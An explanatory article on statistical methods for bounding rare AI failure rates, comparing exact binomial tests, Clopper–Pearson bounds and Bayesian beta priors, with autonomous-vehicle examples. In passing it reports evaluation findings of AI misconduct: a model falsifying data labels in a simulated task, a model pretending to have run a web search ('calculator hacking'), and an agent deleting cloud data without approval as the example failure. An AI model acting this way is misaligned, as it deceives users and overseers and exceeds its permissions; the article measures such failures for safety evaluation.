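# Pre-specified frequentist tests and Bayesian posteriors for rare failure rates in AI evaluations

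## Failure rates and the two kinds of answer

Before releasing an AI system, developers and outside evaluators run it many times and count how often it does something it should not. The tolerable rate of serious failures is low, so they often observe few failures or none, and must then infer from that count how often the system fails. The problem is older than AI. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying the risk of AI agents, traces the standard bounds for zero observed failures to Clopper and Pearson (1934) and Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). It also cites Littlewood and Strigini (1993) on why demonstrating a very small failure probability takes very many trials.

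A frequentist evaluator fixes a procedure before seeing any data and calculates how often it would give a wrong verdict over many repetitions. A Bayesian evaluator starts with a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, updates it with the results, and reports the probability that the rate is low enough. Both reports tend to contain the figure 95%, which makes them easy to confuse.

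Suppose a developer must show that a coding agent takes a forbidden action, such as deleting cloud data without the user's approval, in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports rates of flagged misaligned behavior on either side of this threshold, from a simulation on 54,218 internal coding tasks. An automated monitor raised 34 flags at severity 3 or higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, for GPT-6 Astra (0.063%) and 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%).

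### What a failure rate belongs to

A *run* is one attempt by the system under test, scored as failure or no failure. The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that a run is a failure when its input is drawn from a stated distribution, called the *target distribution*. For the coding agent, this might be the traffic the developer expects after release.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that p depends on the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol as well as on the model, so changing any of these can change p even if the model stays the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make a similar point about attacks on AI systems. They treat an observed success rate as an estimate of a population quantity, which has no definite value until someone specifies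 the distribution of attack goals, the criteria for success and the conditions of the attack.

Changing only the inputs can move a failure rate across the developer's threshold. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested GPT-6 Astra before release, gave the model a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. According to OpenAI, the model did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, 20,000 runs produced no false label. This is a *clean result*, meaning an evaluation of n runs that found no failure.

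The scoring rule matters just as much. In the coding simulation, the monitor also flagged Astra at severity 1 or 2 on 13.62% of the tasks. Low-severity behavior is typically something like overstated confidence. A developer who counted those flags as failures would report a rate more than 200 times higher for the same model on the same tasks.

Sampling settings have a smaller but measurable effect. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model switched between refusing and complying with the same prompt under different random seeds. The average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

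The surrounding software belongs on the list too. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older model, removed its last response and had a new model write a replacement. This method predicted the rate after release fairly well for most types of misbehavior. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the test and production environments.

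Choosing a target distribution therefore takes care. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of benchmark questions from performance on all the similar questions the benchmark might have contained. Estimates for the wider population are less certain because they also depend on which questions were chosen. Deployment traffic is a third population, and it changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more within one model's deployment than from one deployment to the next, although updates to the system prompt and other adjustments make that comparison less clear. A developer who names "deployment traffic" as the target should probably also name the period.

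More runs cannot correct a mismatch between the inputs tested and the inputs the claim covers. Kaur points out that a system could fail on every input of a kind that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of deployment. The test would then probably show no failures, even though the failure rate in deployment would be close to one.

### Independent runs with one common rate

With the target fixed, the simplest statistical model has two assumptions. Each run fails with the same probability p, and the outcome of one run carries no information about the outcome of another once p is known. The number of failures then follows the binomial distribution, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to counts of harmful outputs. The probability of exactly k failures in n runs is

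P(k failures in n runs) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here pᵏ is the probability that k particular runs fail, (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability that the other n − k succeed, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs fail.

Runs can have the same failure rate even if some tasks are far more likely than others to cause failure. If the evaluator draws a fresh task at random for each run, every run has the same chance of failure before its task is drawn, equal to the average failure rate over the target distribution. Outcomes can be correlated when runs share something, for instance when an evaluator repeats the same few tasks or writes hundreds of prompts from one template.

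After the evaluation, n and k are known but p is not. The same formula, treated as a function of p, is the *likelihood*. It gives the probability of the observed data under each candidate rate, but it is not a probability distribution over the rates themselves. The frequentist and Bayesian approaches use the likelihood differently.

If none of n runs fails, the likelihood is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 misses the requirement, but it still has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. For 520 runs, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, Kaur puts the chance at 59.4%. A thousand runs without a failure are therefore weak evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

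### Tests and the errors they make

A *hypothesis test* is a rule that uses data to decide whether to reject a stated hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is that the agent is unsafe, meaning that p is at least 1 in 1,000, and rejecting it means passing the agent. In a *pre-specified test*, the evaluator fixes the sample size or stopping rule, the statistic and the pass criterion before seeing any data. One such test runs the coding agent 2,995 times and passes it only if it never fails.

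The test can go wrong by passing an unsafe system or by failing a safe one. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 passes with probability 0.999²⁹⁹⁵, just under 5%, and a worse agent passes less often, which limits the first kind of error. The second kind is more common. An agent that fails in only 1 of 10,000 runs is well within the requirement but fails the test 26% of the time, and an agent at 1 in 2,000, also within the requirement, fails it 78% of the time. For a fixed number of runs, a more lenient pass criterion rejects fewer safe systems but passes more unsafe ones.

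The *confidence level* is one minus the capped error rate, so 95% here. An *upper confidence bound* gives the same kind of guarantee in the form of a number, a computed limit that falls below the true rate in at most a stated share of repeated experiments, here 5%. *Coverage* is the share of repeated experiments in which an interval contains the true rate. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), which tests language models on translating text into an engineering notation, gives a typical upper bound. After 604 cases without a failure, it puts the failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, and limits the claim to prompts, software and models like those tested.

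### Priors and posteriors

The Bayesian calculation needs one more ingredient. The *prior* is a probability distribution over the possible values of p that describes what the evaluator takes to be plausible before the data. Multiplying it by the likelihood at each value of p, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the *posterior*, the distribution after the data:

posterior(p) ∝ prior(p) × likelihood(p)

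An evaluator can use the posterior to find the probability that p is below 1 in 1,000, or to find a *credible interval*, which is a range that contains a stated share of the posterior probability. For example, *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports a 0.9 probability that even the hardest task in a set has a pass rate of at least 3%.

### What each side asserts

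The frequentist developer can state: "This procedure passes an unsafe system at most 5% of the time." The Bayesian developer can state: "Given this prior and these data, the rate is below 1 in 1,000 with probability 95%." In symbols:

- P(pass | p) ≤ 0.05 for every p ≥ 0.001
- P(p < 0.001 | data) = 0.95, under the stated prior

The vertical bar means "given", and the two approaches put different things after it. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) distinguishes the two kinds of interval in the same way. For a frequentist interval, the parameter has a fixed, unknown value, and the probability is over the samples that could have been drawn. For a Bayesian interval, the probability is over the possible values of the parameter, given the observed sample.

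Jerzy Neyman, who laid the formal foundation for confidence intervals in the 1930s, considered whether the true value lies between two computed limits with the stated probability. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) quotes his conclusion: "The answer is obviously in the negative." The paper illustrates this with a deliberately silly procedure that takes two observations and reports an interval containing every number if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. The procedure is right half the time, so it has 50% coverage, yet anyone who looks at the interval knows whether it is right.

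The misreading is nonetheless common. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found it in every population studied, including people with long experience. *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)* (2026) takes a less strict view, arguing that one may still quote the 95% after seeing the data, provided one treats the interval as one of the many the procedure could have generated and attaches no particular numerical values to it. That is a reasonable way to talk about the procedure, but it still doesn't give the developer a probability that this agent's rate is below 1 in 1,000.

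A small calculation shows how much the two statements can differ. Suppose every candidate agent is either safe, failing in 1 of 10,000 runs, or unsafe, failing in 1 of 1,000. The prior is then a single number, the share of candidates that are unsafe.

| Unsafe share before testing | Posterior probability that the agent is safe after 2,995 clean runs | Clean runs needed for a 95% posterior | Chance that an unsafe agent gets through that many runs |
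|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.3% | 830 | 44% |
| 50% | 93.7% | 3,270 | 3.8% |
| 90% | 62.2% | 5,710 | 0.3% |

The second column follows from the pre-specified test. The test's guarantee is the same in every row, since an unsafe agent passes just under 5% of the time whatever the mix of candidates. But the probability that an agent that passes is safe ranges from 62.2% to 99.3%. When nine in ten candidates are unsafe, a 5% error rate still lets many unsafe agents through, and few safe agents pass alongside them. The statistician Arthur Bowley raised this objection when Neyman first presented his theory of confidence intervals. As Morey and colleagues recount, Bowley doubted that the theory gave people the chance that the true value lies within the limits, which is what they need. He held that finding this chance takes a prior judgment, which the method was supposed to eliminate.

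The last two columns show the reverse case. If the prior makes 10% of candidates unsafe, a developer can correctly report after 830 clean runs that the agent is safe with probability 95%. But a rule of passing every agent that completes 830 clean runs would pass 44% of unsafe agents. *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis* (2022) makes this point about credible intervals, which will not in general contain the true parameter in the stated share of repeated datasets.

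The Bayesian figure also has a long-run meaning. If one candidate in ten is unsafe, then in the long run 95% of the agents that pass after 830 clean runs are safe. This is an average over the pool of candidates, and its accuracy depends on the assumed mix. The frequentist cap of 5% applies to each unsafe agent separately and needs no assumption about the pool, but it doesn't give the share of passing agents that are safe.

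## Tests and bounds fixed before the data

The developer of the coding agent needs a rule that passes an unsafe agent no more than 5% of the time, where "unsafe" means failing in at least 1 in 1,000 runs. The exact binomial test provides such a rule. It is called "exact" because its error rate is calculated directly from the binomial formula rather than from a bell-curve approximation.

### Building the test

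The developer makes four choices before the first run:

1. the threshold p₀, here 0.001
2. the tolerated error α, here 5%
3. the number of failures c that a passing agent may have
4. the number of runs n

The first three choices determine the smallest acceptable n. An agent exactly at the threshold must have at most an α chance of c or fewer failures:

Σ C(n, k) × p₀ᵏ × (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ α, summing over k = 0, 1, ..., c

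The developer then runs the agent n times, counts the failures and passes the agent if there are c or fewer.

Checking the error at the threshold p₀ is enough, because an agent with a higher failure rate is less likely to have c or fewer failures. Chang (2026) proves this for c = 0 in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*. If p is at least p₀, then (1 − p)ⁿ is at most (1 − p₀)ⁿ, so a sample size that controls the error at p₀ controls it at every higher rate.

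With no failures allowed, the condition is 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2, which rounds up to the 2,995 runs in the earlier example. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) reaches the same number for checking that a detector of AI-written text falsely flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 human-written documents. The paper requires the auditor to fix both the detector and the audit size before seeing any outcomes.

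Tightening the error limit from 10% to 1% raises the length of the clean test from 2,302 runs to 4,603. The right limit depends on what happens after a pass. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, argue for lenient limits in early drug studies, where a wrong pass leads only to another trial. Their example is a treatment meant to protect patients from hearing loss caused by the cancer drug cisplatin, which affects up to 31% of patients at the dose they consider. If seven patients get the treatment and none has hearing loss, the rate is below 31% with 90% confidence. A wrong pass is more serious for a coding agent about to go to customers.

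Public benchmarks are too small for this test. The largest harmful-prompt set that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so even zero failures on it would not establish a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 5% error.

Test results often come with a *p-value*, which is a different quantity from the failure rate p. Here it is the probability that an agent exactly at the threshold would have no more failures than the developer observed. After 2,995 runs without a failure, the p-value is 0.999²⁹⁹⁵, just under 0.05. With one failure in those runs, it would be about 0.20, so the agent would not pass.

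### Allowing some failures

The clean test gives the 5% guarantee with the fewest runs, but it rejects many good agents, including 26% of those that fail in only 1 of 10,000 runs. A test's *power* is the probability that it passes an agent that deserves to pass, so the clean test's power for these agents is 74%.

The developer can raise the power by allowing one failure (c = 1) and doing more runs. This plan needs 4,742 runs, 58% more than the plan that allows no failures. An agent at the threshold still passes only 5% of the time, but the agent at 1 in 10,000 now passes about 92% of the time, up from 74%.

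| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing at 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 99% | 46% |

The last column shows how hard it is to pass an agent whose rate is only half the threshold. To give that agent an 80% chance of passing, the developer would have to allow 12 failures in about 19,400 runs. An agent that fails once in 100,000 runs already passes the clean test 97% of the time, so allowing a failure would gain little. The best plan depends on how good the developer expects the agent to be. If that expectation is wrong, the developer wastes runs or rejects a good agent, but the 5% guarantee still holds.

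However, the developer has to choose c in advance. Switching from the clean plan to the one-failure plan after a failure gives unsafe agents a second chance to pass, which raises the error above 5%.

### From a test to an upper bound

A pass or fail verdict doesn't distinguish an agent with no failures in 4,742 runs from one with a single failure, because both pass. An upper confidence bound is lower for the agent with no failures, and the developer can compute it by running the same test against every possible threshold.

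Suppose the developer observes k failures in n runs. For a high threshold, such as 10%, so few failures would be very unlikely, and the test rejects the hypothesis that the rate is that high. For a low enough threshold the test cannot reject. The upper bound U is the point where the verdict changes, the rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability exactly α:

P(k or fewer failures in n runs | p = U) = α

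This bound falls below the true rate only when the evaluation produces so few failures that, at the true rate, the probability of seeing that many or fewer is less than α. All such counts together have probability at most α, so with α = 0.05 the bound is too low in at most 5% of repeated evaluations.

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, introduced the method with both a lower and an upper limit, and included charts for planning the sample size. Software now computes the upper limit directly as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this form to bound how often an AI filter misses an attack. Here, n is the number of malicious examples in a set reserved for certification and for choosing the prompt, and k is the number of these the filter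 missed.

For the coding agent, the 95% upper bound after 2,995 runs is just under 0.1% with no failures and 0.158% with one. After 4,742 runs, it is 0.063% with no failures, just under 0.1% with one and 0.133% with two. The same calculation works for larger counts. OpenAI's coding simulation produced 34 high-severity flags, a rate of 0.063%, which gives an upper bound of 0.083% if the tasks were independent and OpenAI had fixed their number beforehand.

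After a clean result the equation has a simple solution. The probability of no failures is (1 − U)ⁿ, and setting it equal to α gives

U = 1 − α^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, this bound is close to 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − U) is close to −U when U is small. Kaur credits this *rule of three* to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), while Carter and Woolson cite a 1981 paper by J. A. Lewis on drug surveillance for the same approximation. The rule always overestimates the exact bound, but the gap matters only for very small samples. For 70 clean runs it gives 4.3% against an exact 4.2%, and for 7 runs it gives 43% against 35%.

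Under the rule, a perfect score on AdvBench's 520 prompts puts an upper bound of about 0.57%, or one in 174, on the failure rate. GPT-6 Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs, which bounds its false-label rate at 0.015%. The bound stays above zero however large n is, so, as Chang puts it, a finite run of clean results can support the claim that p is below some small number, but not that p is zero.

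Some papers report a two-sided 95% interval instead, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so the upper limit after a clean result is about 3.7/n. Readers comparing two clean results should check which version each one uses.

### Why the usual error bars fail

The most familiar interval for a proportion takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts about two standard errors:

k/n ± 1.96 × √[(k/n)(1 − k/n)/n]

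If k is zero, the square root is zero too, and the interval runs from 0 to 0 whether there were five runs or five million. The formula uses the observed rate to estimate how much the results would vary, and a rate of zero gives an estimate of no variation.

Looney and McCracken's *Much Ado About Almost Nothing* discusses a dental study that tested whether electrical equipment disrupts implanted nerve stimulators. None of the 70 trials produced a failure, and the researcher wanted a reasonable upper limit on the failure rate. Looney and McCracken compared eight alternatives to the usual formula, and their 95% upper limits ranged from 3.2% to 5.8%. They preferred the Clopper–Pearson limit of 4.2%, partly because it is easy to compute and has a simple formula for planning the sample size.

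The usual interval can also mislead when there is a failure. If the coding agent fails once in 2,995 runs, the upper end of the interval is 0.099%, which appears to meet the requirement. But an agent exactly at the threshold has a 20% chance of failing at most once in that many runs, so a developer who relied on this interval would wrongly pass such an agent 20% of the time, rather than the nominal 2.5%.

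### Discrete counts make exact bounds cautious

The Clopper–Pearson method guarantees at least 95% coverage. The actual coverage is usually higher because failures come in whole numbers, so the developer usually cannot set the error rate to exactly 5%.

Suppose the budget is fixed at 4,000 runs. Allowing one failure would pass an agent at the threshold 9.1% of the time, which is too often, so the developer must allow none. The error is then 1.8%, well below the limit, but the stricter test is also harder for good agents to pass. With 4,741 runs the test still allows no failures, and an agent that fails 1 in 10,000 runs passes 62% of the time. With 4,742 runs the test allows one failure, and the same agent passes 92% of the time. A developer who can choose n freely should therefore choose one of the sample sizes in the table above.

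The same thing happens to the upper bound. With no failures in 2,995 runs, it takes its lowest possible value, just under 0.1%. If an agent's true failure rate is 0.05%, the bound is therefore always above that rate, and its coverage is 100%.

*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes the trade-off between exact and approximate intervals. An exact interval cannot fall short of its stated coverage, which is why some regulators require one, but approximate intervals can be narrower. When a wrong pass is the more serious error, the extra width is probably worth accepting. An exact interval has almost no disadvantage in a clean test planned for 2,995 runs, where the error at the threshold is already 4.996%.

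### Test miles for autonomous vehicles

The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organization. It examines how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. Each mile counts as a run, and the threshold is the 2013 rate for American drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

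With no deaths allowed, the formula for the clean test gives 275 million miles at 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. For less rare events the distances are much shorter:

| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
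| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, with 80% power, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The gap between 275 million and 11 billion miles comes from statistical power. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would complete 275 million miles without a death only about 9% of the time. A fleet ten times safer would do so 74% of the time, which is also how often the agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass the clean test. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before release, and called for other methods alongside it, such as simulation and pilot studies.

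*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the billion-mile estimates from RAND and two companies rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for low crash counts. The objection does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the binomial formula. It matters little for the 11-billion-mile figure, where the expected number of deaths is near 100 and an exact calculation gives about 12.9 billion miles. But the objection is correct for much safer fleets. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the RAND formula gives 177 million miles, which is less than the exact test requires even with no deaths. An exact plan with 80% power would allow two deaths in about 578 million miles.

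The calculation also assumes that the failure rate is constant. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that companies update their vehicles during testing, so the early miles may have been driven by a different system. A redesign after a fatal crash might even make the earlier data obsolete. Developers of AI agents have the same problem if they change a model or its safeguards partway through an evaluation.

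Waymo reports that its driverless taxis had traveled 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths. The taxis accumulated these miles while carrying passengers, not in tests before release. The mileage doesn't provide the test that Kalra and Paddock described, because Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes than expected from its benchmark for human drivers, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes compared with an expected 58.

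A count of zero crashes needs an upper bound, as Waymo's city figures show. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in these crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. It drove 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.045 crashes per million miles, well under the human benchmark of 0.15. It drove only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, where the bound is 0.35, above the human benchmark of 0.22. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of recording no such crashes over that distance.

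### Exact bounds for a single prompt

Language models can be tested much faster than cars, but exact bounds can still be wide. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* applied the Clopper–Pearson method to one prompt at a time, so the only randomness came from sampling the model's output. In one experiment, Microsoft's Phi-4 was prompted for the ingredients of an explosive, and a response counted as harmful if it named any of three acids.

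Each method had a budget of 1,000 generated tokens (word fragments). At most settings the two-sided 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.264, which is what only about 12 responses with no failures would give. A similar prompt to Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, gave upper limits between 0.038 and 0.052, which correspond to roughly 70 to 95 such responses. A developer with a failure-rate threshold of 1 in 1,000 would learn almost nothing from either result.

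The paper also criticizes the interval's jumps. In another example, the limits changed abruptly as four harmful responses appeared during sampling. For the coding agent, a failure on run 2,996 would raise the upper bound from 0.100% to 0.158%. Such jumps matter little if the evaluator fixed n in advance and computes the bound once, but they matter more if the evaluator watches the bound during the evaluation and can stop while it is low.

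The paper's main concern is the lower limit, which stays at zero until sampling produces a failure. Its method instead searches the tree of possible responses for harmful ones and adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The total is a lower bound on the failure rate that holds with certainty, because it does not depend on a random sample. For Llama 3.2 on the explosives prompt, the search found bounds as high as 6 in 10 million, although ordinary sampling with the same budget had found no harmful responses. According to the paper, the harmful responses it found show that the model cannot be certified as safe. That follows if the requirement is a failure rate of zero. But a model with such a low lower bound could still meet a requirement of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 runs, and the developer would need an upper bound to show that it does.

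## Posteriors when failures are few or absent

To report the probability that the coding agent is safe, the developer needs a prior for the failure rate p. The earlier example allowed only two rates, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. In practice p could be anything from 0 to 1, so the prior has to cover that whole range. For failure counts, Bayesian evaluators often choose a *beta distribution* because it makes the update simple.

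### The beta-binomial update

A beta distribution has two positive parameters, a and b, which set its shape. Its density at each failure rate p is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

The likelihood of k failures in n runs is proportional to pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, and the product is another beta density:

Beta(a, b) before the data → Beta(a + k, b + n − k) after k failures in n runs

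To update a Beta(a, b) prior, the developer adds the number of failures to a and the number of successful runs to b. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback interpret the prior as equivalent to having already seen a failures in a + b runs. The prior's mean is a/(a + b). A Beta(1, 9999) prior therefore represents one failure in 10,000 earlier runs. The parameters need not be whole numbers.

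The update takes little enough computation to repeat for every prompt in a benchmark. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* did so for JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. It found a 0.9 probability that, for at least one request, the tested system responded safely less than 2% of the time.

If none of the n runs fails, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a, b + n) posterior. The runs change only the second parameter, and a is still the number the developer chose, which is why the prior matters so much when there are no failures.

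### Three priors after 3,000 clean runs

Suppose the coding agent completes 3,000 runs without a failure. The Bayesian 95% upper limit is the failure rate with 95% of the posterior probability below it.

| Prior | Earlier runs it represents | Posterior | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1 failure in 2 | Beta(1, 3001) | 1.0 in 1,000 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | half a failure in 1 | Beta(½, 3000½) | 0.64 in 1,000 |
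| Informative, Beta(1, 9999) | 1 failure in 10,000 | Beta(1, 12999) | 0.23 in 1,000 |

The *uniform prior* gives every rate between 0 and 1 the same density. The upper limit it produces almost equals the exact bound from the pre-specified test. After k failures in n runs, the exact bound is the 95th percentile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). The uniform prior's limit is the 95th percentile of Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), which is the exact bound with one more successful run. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* describes the exact interval as the uniform-prior interval with the prior information removed. For the coding agent, a developer with a uniform prior needs 2,994 clean runs to reach a 95% posterior probability that the agent meets the requirement, while the test requires 2,995.

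A uniform prior is uniform on only one scale, so it is not a neutral way to express ignorance. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) lists three common "non-informative" priors, each flat on a different scale. The uniform prior is flat in p, Jeffreys' prior is flat in an arcsine transformation of p, and the Haldane prior is flat in the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives equivalent priors whatever scale the evaluator uses for the failure rate. For a fixed number of runs, the rule gives Beta(½, ½), but it gives a different prior under some other stopping rules. The density of Beta(½, ½) rises steeply near 0 and near 1. If no run fails, the peak near 1 disappears from the posterior and the one near 0 remains, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about a third lower than with the uniform prior.

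The *Haldane prior*, Beta(0, 0), has a density proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)]. The area under that curve is infinite, so the prior isn't a probability distribution. With at least one failure and one success, the posterior is still proper, Beta(k, n − k). But with no failures, the posterior density behaves like 1/p near zero and its area remains infinite, so the developer can't calculate any probabilities from it. A Beta(a, a) prior with a tiny positive a doesn't solve the problem. Winkler and colleagues show that the upper limit after a test with no failures approaches zero as a shrinks.

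### The next 3,000 runs

A company deciding whether to deploy the agent may care less about p than about whether the agent will fail in use. The posterior answers this directly. For each possible p, the chance of no failure in the next m runs is (1 − p)ᵐ, and averaging this over the posterior after n clean runs gives approximately

P(no failure in the next m runs) ≈ [(b + n) / (b + n + m)]ᵃ

The formula is exact when a = 1. With the uniform prior and n = m = 3,000, it gives a probability of 3,001/6,001 for no failures, so the chance of at least one failure is about 50%. With Jeffreys' prior the chance is 29%, and with Beta(1, 9999) it is 19%.

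Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, derived the same kind of formula for hours of operation. Using a prior meant to represent ignorance, they found that software that has run for some time without failing has a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. They preferred the Bayesian approach because it gives a probability for the event of interest rather than only a statement about a parameter. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models and reports a range of answers over a set of priors.

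Using a single value of p in place of the posterior gives very different answers depending on the value. If p is zero, the observed rate, the chance of at least one failure in the next 3,000 runs is also zero. If p is 1 in 1,000, roughly the upper limit under the uniform prior, the chance is 95%.

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, suggest a "Rule of Four" for the number of failures in another n runs. The rule of three puts an upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate, which means an average of at most three failures in those runs. The actual number varies around its average, so its upper limit should be higher, though some people have mistakenly used three for that as well. With the uniform prior, the chance of more than three failures is about 6%, and the chance of more than four is about 3%.

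Which prior gives the lowest risk depends on the number of future runs. Beta(1, 9999) gave the lowest risk for 3,000 runs, but beyond about 30,000 runs Jeffreys' prior gives a lower one, because it leaves more probability on extremely small failure rates. Over the next million runs, the chance of at least one failure is 99.7% with the uniform prior, 98.7% with Beta(1, 9999) and 94.5% with Jeffreys' prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note more generally that whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim and on the data.

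### Putting probability on exactly zero

Under any beta prior, the probability that p is exactly zero is itself zero. A developer who thinks the agent might never fail can give that possibility its own share of the prior, w, and spread the rest uniformly. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace this idea to a 1932 paper by Haldane, the biologist for whom the Haldane prior is named. After n clean runs, the probability that p is exactly zero becomes

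w(n + 1) / (wn + 1)

Suppose the prior puts probability w = 1% on a failure rate of exactly zero and spreads the rest uniformly between 0 and 1. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the probability that the rate is zero rises to 96.8%. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is then zero, and the chance of at least one failure in the next 3,000 runs is 1.6%, compared with 50% under the uniform prior alone.

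The change is so large because an agent that never fails is certain to produce a clean result, while under the uniform prior the average probability of a clean result is 1/(n + 1). The clean result is therefore 3,001 times more probable if the agent never fails than under the uniform prior. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference* gives the same ratio, n + 1, for any general law with no observed exceptions, and argues that statisticians who refuse to put probability on such a law have missed the problem that doing so was meant to solve. As Etz and Wagenmakers describe it, the philosopher C. D. Broad had shown that under a uniform prior a general law cannot become probable until someone has checked nearly every case. Jeffreys thought this was absurd, since nobody would then be reasonably sure that apple trees always bear apples. Between 1919 and 1923 he and the mathematician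 Dorothy Wrinch proposed giving the law a prior probability of its own.

*Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* (Möller and Ahrenfeldt, 2021) leaves the lump of prior probability at zero out of its comparison of methods for medical studies, because the lump's size would be subjective and would strongly influence the result. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) defends the lump for simple safety-critical programs, where a proof or a detailed analysis can give real grounds for thinking that the code has no faults. If the probability of no faults is 90%, the program has at least a 90% chance of never failing.

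A lump of prior probability at exactly zero is harder to defend for a coding agent that chooses its words partly at random, since almost any output has some small probability. It would be easier to defend if a permission system outside the model made the forbidden action impossible. In either case, a single failure eliminates the lump because, as *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) points out, a failure has zero probability under the hypothesis that failures never happen. Only the uniform part of the prior would then remain. After one failure in 3,000 runs, it would put the chance of failure on the next run at about 0.67 in 1,000, twice the figure it would give after 3,000 runs without a failure.

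### The dispute over the zero-failure prior

Tuyl and colleagues support the uniform prior among non-informative priors and show that most of the other common choices do not reproduce the rule of three. Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, also defends the uniform prior for data with more than two categories, such as severity grades. The paper argues that a more recent "overall objective" prior is inadequate when some categories have no observations.

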